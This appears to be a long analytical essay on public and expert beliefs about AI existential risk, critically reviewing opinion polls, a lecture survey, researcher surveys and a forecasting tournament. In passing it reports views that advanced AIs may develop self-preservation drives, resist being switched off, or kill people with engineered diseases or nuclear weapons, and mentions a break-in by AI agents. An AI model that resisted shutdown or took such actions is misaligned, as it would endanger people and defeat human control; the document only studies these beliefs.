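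Participants who read about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the increase was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the increase was 0.31 points, about 3% of the range. This last increase was no longer significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

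The effects on views of immediate harms were inconsistent. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risks thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred (−0.42 on the 10-point scale) but were more likely to occur (+0.36). Neither effect was quite significant after correction, and both were close to zero in the larger third experiment. The experiments therefore give little support to the complaint. People in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

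The experiments are harder to use for working out what causes beliefs about risk. Five headlines contain few arguments and little evidence that readers haven't met before, so a small change may be the correct response. Readers might also change their ratings because they take the headlines as a sign that serious newspapers now worry about extinction, which is some evidence of risk, or just because they feel frightened. Hoes and Gilardi recorded feelings towards AI in the second experiment and published their data, so other researchers could at least check whether the headlines changed feelings and ratings together.

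Another difficulty is that the capability question asked people how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Someone can believe that AI could cause a catastrophe and still doubt that it will. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

### A public lecture at Harvard

The audience of a book event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 heard far more argument. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI might cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026)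 reports the results.

Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer rose from the range centred on 50% to the one centred on 70%.

That makes the change look larger than it was, because the median can only jump from one range to the next. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The odds therefore rose by a factor of about 1.3, which is similar in size to the difference Thaler found between welcome and unwelcome messages containing no information.

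People who had heard less about the subject changed their answers more.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This would be expected if people were responding to the arguments, since an argument is new evidence only to someone who has not already considered it. The groups started with similar estimates. But newcomers may also be more easily swayed by a confident speaker, and the figure for experts is based on two people changing their answers.

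Kestin and Soares suggest that the changes reflected real updating, because people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. But a moving speech or social pressure could also raise both estimates and confidence. Although the survey was anonymous, people had just spent an hour listening to someone who thinks the risk is very high, and may have felt they were expected to give a higher answer.

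There was no control group, such as one that heard a talk of the same length by someone who thinks the risk is low. If both talks had moved newcomers 12 points in the speaker's direction, that would have suggested they were responding to whichever case they heard. The audience was also unusual in that 93% already agreed before the event that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll. About half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the matched results, and those who disliked the talk may have been less willing to fill in a second survey.

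A Bayesian would also expect the talk to leave her estimate unchanged on average. If Ruth knew beforehand that the talk would raise her estimate to 5%, it should already have been 5%. People who go to hear the co-author of a book with this title know roughly what he will argue. They might still all raise their estimates if his arguments were stronger than they expected. Because they all heard the same talk, we can't tell from a single evening whether the arguments were stronger than expected.

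### What people find compelling

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), advocates who want the public to press for AI regulation, tested which warnings were most likely to move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they gave 1,063 Americans 18 short messages about jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs and children scored highest. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups.

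Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low scores of messages about existential risk partly to people's reluctance to think about their own deaths. Yet messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also bring death to mind, scored higher. The scores are also relative, so a low score means only that the other messages were more compelling.

A low score also does not mean that people reject the claim. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Many people evidently hold the belief without acting on it. They may see nothing they could do, or they may have ticked "likely" without much thought. In either case, researchers cannot infer risk beliefs from how strongly a message motivates people.

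The tone of a message and the expertise of its author can also affect judgements of AI, sometimes in unexpected ways. In *Expertise and emotion* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), 102 students in China read 24 invented posts on Weibo, a social media platform. All the posts were negative about AI, but half were much more emotional than the others, and half appeared under the profiles of people with obvious expertise. Students rated AI as more useful after reading the more emotional posts (4.83 against 4.52 on a 7-point scale) and after reading posts by experts (4.77 against 4.58).

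The emotional posts also made students more anxious about AI. As the affect heuristic predicts, greater anxiety was associated with lower perceived usefulness in Liu and colleagues' statistical model, but something else about the posts more than offset this effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that students distrusted the experts and reacted against strong emotion.

The content of the posts may be a simpler explanation. An angry post complaining that AI will replace half the workforce implies that AI works very well. Each invented author had their own posts, so the experiment could not separate the effect of an author's expertise or tone from the effect of what the posts said. It also had no group that read nothing, so it cannot show that criticism made students think better of AI than they had before. Since nobody gave a probability of harm, the experiment shows little about risk beliefs.

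### Polls before and after the events of 2026

The available polls cannot show whether the Hugging Face hack in July 2026 or Jacob Coxon's resignation post that September moved public opinion more. A comparison might have shown whether the public responds more to incidents or to warnings.

The closest comparison comes from Reuters/Ipsos polls, which have asked Americans since March whether AI is having a negative impact on society. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 36% said so in August, after the break-in, and 39% in a poll that ended on 20 September, after the resignation post. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about the same size, chance alone could easily produce a 3-point difference. The question is also about AI's current impact, which people could rate as negative because of job losses or electricity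 bills.

Other polls were taken at the wrong time or have no earlier result to compare with. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives a good baseline. In late June, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the same as in 2023. But Pew asks this question only once a year, so its next result will combine the effects of both events and everything since.

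Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that in a September poll of 2,064 adults for Politico, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, or 63% in total. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) had already found nearly as many people who believed AI could threaten civilisation. The questions differ too much to show that opinion stayed the same, but the earlier result makes it less likely that the 63% reflects a sudden reaction to the week's headlines.

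| Poll | Date in 2026 | Question | Result | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 29 May to 3 June | AI extinction is likely | 27% | None |
| Pew Research Center | 22 to 28 June | More concerned than excited about AI | 52% | 50% in 2025 |
| Reuters/Ipsos | To 20 September | AI's impact on society is negative | 39% | 36% in August |
| Politico | 13 to 15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | None |

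Opinion was also changing before either event. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that more Americans saw AI as harmful in their daily lives and in education than before. Axios notes that worries about jobs, power bills and data centres had turned people against AI long before the debate about extinction reached them. A rise between June and September could just be part of this trend.

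Between 2023 and 2026, concern that AI would end humanity rose among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that it went from 42% to 61% among liberals and from 45% to 44% among conservatives. The two groups started at almost the same level and lived through the same incidents, so their initial levels of concern cannot explain why only liberals became more worried. Liberals may have read more about the risks or had more trust in the people issuing warnings. They may also have grown more critical of AI because President Trump supports its rapid development. Druckman and McGrath found these explanations hard to separate, and a poll cannot separate them either.

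Answering the original question would require surveying the same people at least three times: before July, between the two events and after the resignation post. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to a baseline. It reports surveys of 1,330 US adults in February and March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. Surveying the June and July respondents again now would show how much their views have changed, but it is too late to find out what they thought in August.

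Even perfectly timed surveys would not show that feeling caused a change in belief, because the post was evidence as well as being more emotional than a technical report about the hack. Most people cannot judge what a break-in by AI agents implies about the risk of extinction, so they may reasonably learn more from hearing that someone who worked on these systems resigned over the danger.

### Whether to remove feelings from beliefs about risk

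The case for removing feelings is strong when the aim is to estimate a probability. Whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 does not depend on whether the forecaster slept badly. Even feelings about AI itself are a poor guide to the size of the risk, because dread may be about as intense when the probability is 1% as when it is 20%.

Some feelings carry information. Suppose an experienced engineer feels uneasy about 70% of the machines that turn out to be faulty and 35% of the sound ones. Her unease then has a likelihood ratio of 2, even if she cannot say what is bothering her, and a company that told her to ignore it would lose evidence. We can calculate this ratio only because somebody eventually finds out which machines were faulty. Nobody has a record of feelings and outcomes like this for predictions of extinction. AI researchers could build one for smaller questions, such as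 whether a model cheated on a test, by noting how uneasy they feel before they find out. They could then learn whose unease deserves attention.

Feelings can also express how much an outcome matters. A 3% chance of losing a tenth of humanity means about 25 million deaths on average, so Ruth could be deeply worried about AI without exaggerating its risk. Axios compares Hubinger's warning to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The passengers' alarm would reflect a judgement that 10% is far too high for something so terrible, not a mistake about the number. But if people let the severity of an outcome raise their estimate of its probability, they will count that severity twice when they multiply the probability by the harm.

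Some critics dismiss warnings about AI because of the fear they express or provoke. *Big bang, low bar* discusses an editorial in *Nature* that called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday and described such narratives as fearmongering. The paper replies that the worse an outcome would be, the lower its probability must be before we can safely ignore it. An accusation of fearmongering is also about a speaker's methods. It may be a reason to trust the speaker less, but it doesn't show that the speaker's claim is false.

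Discovering that a feeling shaped a belief is still a reason to revise it. Suppose Owen realises that his prior would have been 5% instead of 20% if he had not watched so many films about murderous robots. He should start again from 5%, or odds of 1:19, and apply the likelihood ratio of 3 for the Hugging Face hack. This gives odds of 3:19, or about 14%, which is well below his 43% but also well above zero. Ruth might realise that she would have started at 10% instead of 1% if she did not enjoy using AI so much. Her odds after the hack would then be 3:9, or 25%, so she would think the catastrophe more likely than Owen does after his correction.

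## What predicts AI researchers' views of catastrophic risk

People who know a subject well may rely less on their overall feeling about it. In a 2000 study by Yoav Ganzach, financial analysts judging unfamiliar assets seemed to start from a general impression, expecting high returns and low risk from the ones they liked. When they knew the assets, they expected higher returns from the riskier ones. That is closer to how markets work, since few investors will hold a risky asset unless they expect it to earn more.

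Toxicologists are a less reassuring example. In 1992 Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic found that toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as less dangerous than those in universities and government did. Later in the decade, Slovic and others asked British toxicologists to rate 30 chemicals from bad to good, then to judge the risk from an exposure less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. Nearly every chemical should pose almost no risk at that exposure, but 95 of the 97 toxicologists tended to see more risk in the chemicals they had rated as worse. Some may have doubted that the regulator's level was safe for every chemical, but the result suggests that feelings can influence experts too.

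Analysts get more feedback than toxicologists. They can watch the price of a familiar share every day, while toxicologists rarely find out whether a tiny exposure harmed anyone. If feedback is what weakens the influence of feelings, AI researchers should be good at judging whether a model will solve a problem, because they can run it and see. They get no such feedback about human extinction, so their expertise may not stop them relying on feelings when they estimate its probability.

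Researchers seem to rely less on a single overall feeling when they judge AI in general, which would fit the weaker inverse correlation that Brauner and colleagues found among them. Luye Bao and others surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. But these results mostly concern ordinary uses of AI, so they are little evidence of how researchers judge the risk of a catastrophe.

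### Two views of AI among 111 experts

Well-known researchers disagree about the probability of catastrophe, which Roman Yampolskiy has put at 99% and Yann LeCun at below 1%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI and their familiarity with eight technical concepts, four of them from AI safety research.

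Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we could always turn them off and that catastrophic risks were overstated. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. The other cluster is the "uncontrollable agent" view, which holds that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

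These are clusters of statements, and many people do not fit neatly into either. Before reading anything, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and has heard others say 50% could reasonably hold both views. The same correlations could come from a single scale running from unconcerned to very concerned, with most people in the middle.

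The table gives average agreement by type of job, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
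| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers disagreed with the others much more about whether people could turn off a misbehaving AI than about whether it would try to preserve itself. The two groups may therefore disagree mainly about how well people could control such a system.

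The groups are very small. The averages are consistent with a sample of only seven safety researchers and 14 people from industry. People in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, but chance could easily explain that difference. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is too large to explain that way, but most of the safety researchers came from a single Cambridge fellowship programme that also supported Field's work.

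### Whether familiarity causes concern

Instrumental convergence is the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of participants knew the concept well or fairly well, and those who knew it better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks were overstated (correlation −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it.

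Familiarity would explain only about 5% of the variation in these answers, and the seven safety researchers could account for most of that. The published averages imply a correlation of about −0.4 between being a safety researcher and saying that the risks are overstated. If being a safety researcher also correlated at 0.5 with knowing about instrumental convergence, then knowing the concept would correlate at 0.5 × −0.4 = −0.20 with calling the risks overstated, even if familiarity made no difference among the other participants.

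Field also reports that 15% of people familiar with scalable oversight (the study of how to supervise AIs more capable than humans) thought we could always turn off an AI, compared with 41% of people less familiar with it. But the familiar group had only about 20 to 25 members, so the 15% is three or four people.

Even a strong correlation would not show which causes which. Reading about instrumental convergence may have made Owen worried, or he may have read about it because he was already worried. Ruth may have skipped reading about it because she thought the risk was too small to be worth her time. She could also know the idea without knowing its name. Half of Field's participants expected AIs to develop drives for self-preservation, although most hardly knew the term "instrumental convergence".

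Explaining researchers' views by what they don't know is risky. The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts, so the same reasoning could suggest that they worry because they don't understand how AI works. Field instead attributes this to their interest in future systems rather than existing ones. That is plausible, but a lack of interest in future systems could equally explain why unconcerned researchers don't know AI safety terms.

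In an experiment, Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four texts: an argument about AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. Participants became slightly more concerned after reading, but the texts' effects did not differ significantly.

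Field sees this as a sign that experts hold robust worldviews and may be defensive. But only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a point on the 5-point scale. A few minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for years of familiarity. And some participants gave reasons for rejecting what they read, such as that trends in computing power may not continue, so they were not necessarily being defensive.

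A better experiment would take researchers who had applied for a long course on AI safety, offer places to a random subset, and ask all the applicants for their probability of catastrophe before and after the course. If familiarity causes concern, those who got a place should raise their estimates more than those who did not. The course would have to include the best objections to the arguments for concern, or the experiment would only test whether one-sided teaching persuades people.

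### Estimates from 2,778 researchers

Field asked for agreement but not for probabilities. The largest survey to ask AI researchers for both the probability of extinction and details of their background is now three years old. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers given in October 2023 by 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading conferences and journals in the previous year.

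The median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, or 10% when the question was about humans losing control of AI. The table compares medians by group.

| Group | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Works in a university | 5% |
| Works in industry | 5% |
| Studied in North America or Europe | 5% |
| Studied in Asia | 10% |
| Had thought little about the question | 5% |
| Had thought a lot about the question | 9% |

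Researchers who had thought more about the question gave higher estimates. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about a subject should improve predictions, but that people may also think about AI risk because it already worries them. Field's correlation has the same problem.

The estimates varied little with seniority. Of all participants, 58% gave a probability of at least 5% to an outcome as bad as extinction. The share was 59% among researchers with at least 1,000 citations and 48% among people who had spent at least 20 years in their field. If long experience of AI corrected a widespread error about extinction, we might expect a larger difference in either direction.

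Researchers who had studied in Asia expected AI to outperform humans at every task 11 years sooner than other researchers did. They also gave extremely good outcomes a higher median probability (15%, against 10%). A belief that AI will soon be very powerful could explain why they expected more from it and also saw a higher risk of extinction. A general liking for AI could explain only why they expected more from it. However, in answer to another question, they gave "extremely bad" outcomes a median probability of 5%, the same as other researchers did.

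Most participants (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The published totals put the figure at about 78% for the other participants. Some of this difference comes from the question's format rather than from a link between attitudes and risk beliefs. Participants had to divide 100% between good, neutral and bad outcomes, so anyone who gave more to the bad ones had less left for the good ones.

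### Who answers a survey about extinction

Critics suspect that surveys like this attract people who already worry about AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main professional association for AI, declined an invitation after reading the questions because he thought many were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". If many others declined for the same reason, the results would overstate how worried researchers are.

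In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. Even if all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the share of researchers giving at least 5% would still be 49%, down from 58%. This assumption is extreme, since people also close surveys because they are busy.

Most of the researchers Grace and colleagues invited never opened the survey, so their views are unknown. Of the 18,459 with working addresses, only 15% took part. To try to avoid attracting people with strong opinions, the team paid participants $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". People in industry were 61% as common among participants as among those who had not replied, but correcting for this would probably change little, because the median answers from industry and universities were the same.

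AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey by the organisation that runs it, adds that the median was still 5% among participants who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI. These participants are unlikely to have joined because they feared extinction, so this is good evidence that the 5% median was not produced by people who did, although it does not show that 5% is accurate. AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024, but the *FAQ* lists its results as "coming soon".

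More recent estimates come from a smaller panel and concern less extreme events. In May and June 2026, the median expert in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The 62% can't be used to update the 5%, because a disaster that kills 50 people is very different from extinction.

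### What researchers worry about most

Researchers gave very different answers when asked an open question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2024 survey of 4,260 researchers who had written AI papers. Only 3.4% of answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" mentioned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

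The 3.4% leaves out related answers that O'Donovan and colleagues counted separately: worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). If no answer fell into more than one category, all five would add up to 12%, including the 3.4%, although some of these people may not have had a catastrophe in mind.

O'Donovan and colleagues describe the result as a corrective to the focus on long-term and speculative risks. But the result does not contradict the median of 5% in the earlier survey. A researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation as her main worry because she sees it every day. Another could give extinction a 1% chance and name it because nothing else would be as terrible. Answers to an open question reflect what comes to mind first, which depends on news and feelings as well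 as probability.

They also object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, arguing that this treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Open-ended questions are better for finding worries that nobody thought to list. But the answers can't be used to check researchers' judgement later, and we can't tell from them whether a person who worries about bias thinks extinction is impossible or merely less urgent.

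The low response rate is a problem for this survey too. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed came from 4.3% of the people they emailed.

Their most useful result for explaining concern is that 5% of researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. AGI is a loosely defined term for AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Researchers who thought it inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. A belief about how capable AI will become explains both answers more easily than a general feeling about AI, because people whose good feeling about AI made them want speed should also worry less about catastrophe. However, the researchers who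 wanted speed may not have been the same people as those who worried.

### Employers, incentives and selection

People often explain someone's estimate of AI risk by who pays them. Safety researchers' grants and jobs depend on others taking the danger seriously, while developers need customers, investors and governments to think their products are safe. If this explanation is right, safety researchers would give high estimates and developers low ones, much as toxicologists' views of chemicals varied with their employer.

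Some evidence fits the idea that working in industry makes researchers worry less about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than those elsewhere to say that the public worries too much about AI. No company researchers named the environment as their main worry, compared with 2% of university researchers. But Grace and colleagues found that the median estimate of the probability of extinction was 5% in both groups. Medians can be equal despite a small difference between groups when many people give the same round number. "Industry" also includes many companies that do not build the most advanced AI, but a strong effect of working in industry should still have been visible.

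Several people who have worked for leading developers have also given very high estimates. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% with no date, and Evan Hubinger at over 10% within a decade. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if governments do not regulate AI and companies do not coordinate to slow down. Working for a developer therefore does not always lead people to play down the risk, but these statements do not show what most employees think, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% is unlikely to make the news.

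Incentives can be made to explain any estimate. A developer might say 1% to protect sales, or 50% to advertise how powerful the product is. A safety researcher might say 50% to get a grant, or 1% to get a job at a developer. An explanation that makes high and low estimates equally probable has a likelihood ratio of 1, so neither kind of estimate is evidence for it. To be testable, it has to make a specific prediction, such as that people lower their estimates after an AI company gives them shares.

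Incentives also don't easily explain why people who share them disagree. In *existential risk from ai survey results*, an older survey of 44 people working on AI safety, staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave much higher estimates of existential risk than the others. All the respondents would presumably benefit if the public took AI risk more seriously. The institute may have attracted people who were already pessimistic, or its staff may have persuaded one another.

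Selection can produce large differences in views between employers' staff without changing anybody's mind. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 graduates think a catastrophe fairly likely and 800 think it very unlikely. Of the worried graduates, 10% go into safety research and 5% join a developer. Of the others, 0.5% go into safety research and 10% join a developer. Safety research then gains 20 worried people and 4 unworried ones, so 83% of its recruits are worried. Developers hire 10 worried people and 80 unworried ones, so 11% of their recruits are worried.

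Audiences select themselves in the same way. Before the Harvard lecture, the audience's average estimate was already about three times the 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Kestin and Soares attribute the difference partly to who chose to attend.

Separating selection from incentives would require recording people's estimates before they start work. If selection explains the differences, future safety researchers and future developers should already disagree as students. If incentives or colleagues explain them, the gap should grow after the students take jobs, and people who move to a different kind of employer should change their estimates. Such a change might also reflect learning, because developers' staff can see systems that the public cannot.

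People make the same accusations about the surveys. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which support work on AI risk, paid for the survey by Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts replies that money for such work is easy to find, so it has little reason to please its funders. O'Donovan and Stilgoe could face a similar charge, because they study responsible innovation, a field that concentrates on the social effects of technology, and their conclusions favour such research. Neither fact reveals an error, so it is more useful to check the questions, the response rates and the data, which Grace and colleagues have published.

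### Measuring feelings and probabilities together

None of these surveys measured both researchers' feelings about AI and their probability of a catastrophe. Grace and colleagues asked for probabilities but not feelings. Field asked for agreement with statements. O'Donovan and colleagues asked what worried people most, but not how strongly they felt or how likely they thought it was. Few, if any, studies measure both in the same experts, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement between researchers comes from feelings.

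Adding a question about feelings would be easy, but a correlation with risk estimates would not show that feelings influence those estimates, because a researcher who gives extinction a 40% chance has good reason to feel dread. One way round this is to follow the study of British toxicologists, which used questions about exposures so small that the answer should hardly have depended on the chemical. AI researchers could give their probability that a program which only sorts holiday photographs will kill anyone by 2030, as well as their probability of an AI catastrophe. Believing that advanced AI is dangerous is no reason to fear the photo program. If those who felt worst about AI also gave higher probabilities for the photo program, their feelings would probably be influencing their estimates, unless they gave higher numbers to every question. A few unrelated questions, such as the chance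 of a large earthquake, would help to check for that.

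## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels on AI risk

AI researchers who answer surveys give a probability in a few minutes and lose nothing if it is wrong. Forecasting tournaments give people months to think, ask them to write down their reasons and pay them for accuracy. This should weaken the influence of feelings, because people who forecast out of dread or enthusiasm will tend to earn less. But organisers can pay directly for accuracy only if the outcome becomes known while the forecaster is alive to be paid.

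### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest tournament on threats to humanity ran from June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute organised it and recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed their forecasts in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, moved to mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments.

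The organisers paid for accuracy on questions that would resolve soon. For distant dates, they rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. They also gave prizes for good written explanations. Hadshar, who wrote a summary with the institute, reports these medians for superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| By the end of | Catastrophe from AI: superforecasters | Catastrophe from AI: experts | Extinction from AI: superforecasters | Extinction from AI: experts |
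|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 about eight times as high as the superforecasters did.

Although their figures were low, the superforecasters did not dismiss the danger. They put the risk of extinction from AI at about five times the risk from nuclear war. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share.

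The groups' disagreement was not mainly about whether AI would become powerful. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI, defined as cheap AI able to replace human labour completely, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

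Much of the remaining disagreement was about what powerful AI could do. Sceptical participants argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places and humanity would defend itself. Worried participants replied that an AI could use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, might act early to stop people from switching it off, and might need to succeed only once. People can examine and dispute these reasons regardless of why someone finds them convincing.

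### How little the debate changed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence about the distant future as Bayesians. They find it easier to explain if people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result would soon embarrass them.

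Karger and colleagues support this by pointing out that the people most convinced of AI risk gave extreme probabilities for the distant future but not for the near future. However, a common argument for concern is that AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses human abilities, and someone who accepts this argument should expect a fairly safe decade followed by a dangerous century. The same people also overestimated how high other participants' risk estimates would be. That looks more like bias, although people who mostly discuss AI with others who share their concern could make this mistake without wanting to reach any particular conclusion.

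Participants may also have heard little that was new to them. A superforecaster who already knew that many AI specialists worry about extinction had no reason to change her estimate just because she met some of them.

Some participants thought the debate was too shallow to test anyone's views. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the superforecaster Peter McCluskey recalls meeting nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The organisers had split the discussion across 59 questions and asked each person to work on at least 15, so he could not concentrate on when AI would become dangerous. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and he could not get them to look closely at why he disagreed. Other participants recalled waiting a week or more for replies from anonymous teammates.

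More time might not have produced more agreement. In a later project, 22 people who disagreed even more sharply also converged very little (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

Before seeing the tournament's results, the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He treated this as a number that some part of his brain supplied when he consulted it. The results persuaded him to lower it to between 20% and 25%. He was reluctant to defer further because the arguments McCluskey reported seemed poor to him. This reluctance could be motivated reasoning, but people should also defer less to a source after finding out that it reasons badly.

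### Checking the short-run forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could explain. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rule of always predicting no change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen.

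Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability they gave to what AI systems went on to achieve.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

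Experts gave these results an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%, so the results favour the experts' view of AI progress by a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The same rapid improvement in language models produced all four surprises, so together they are little stronger as evidence than one alone. Multiplying the ratios for the four tests, which gives about 65, would wrongly treat the tests as independent.

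The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may expect a lot to happen in their own field, whether good or bad. That would explain why forecasts are gloomy about AI but too hopeful about green technology, which general pessimism does not.

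Participants' accuracy on short-run questions had close to zero correlation with their estimates of the various long-term risks, so it did not show whose long-run estimates to trust, which the organisers had hoped it would. Accuracy on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, so a modest connection could have gone unnoticed. A more basic problem is that the participants most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on what would happen in the short run, so the outcomes could not show which group was right about 2100.

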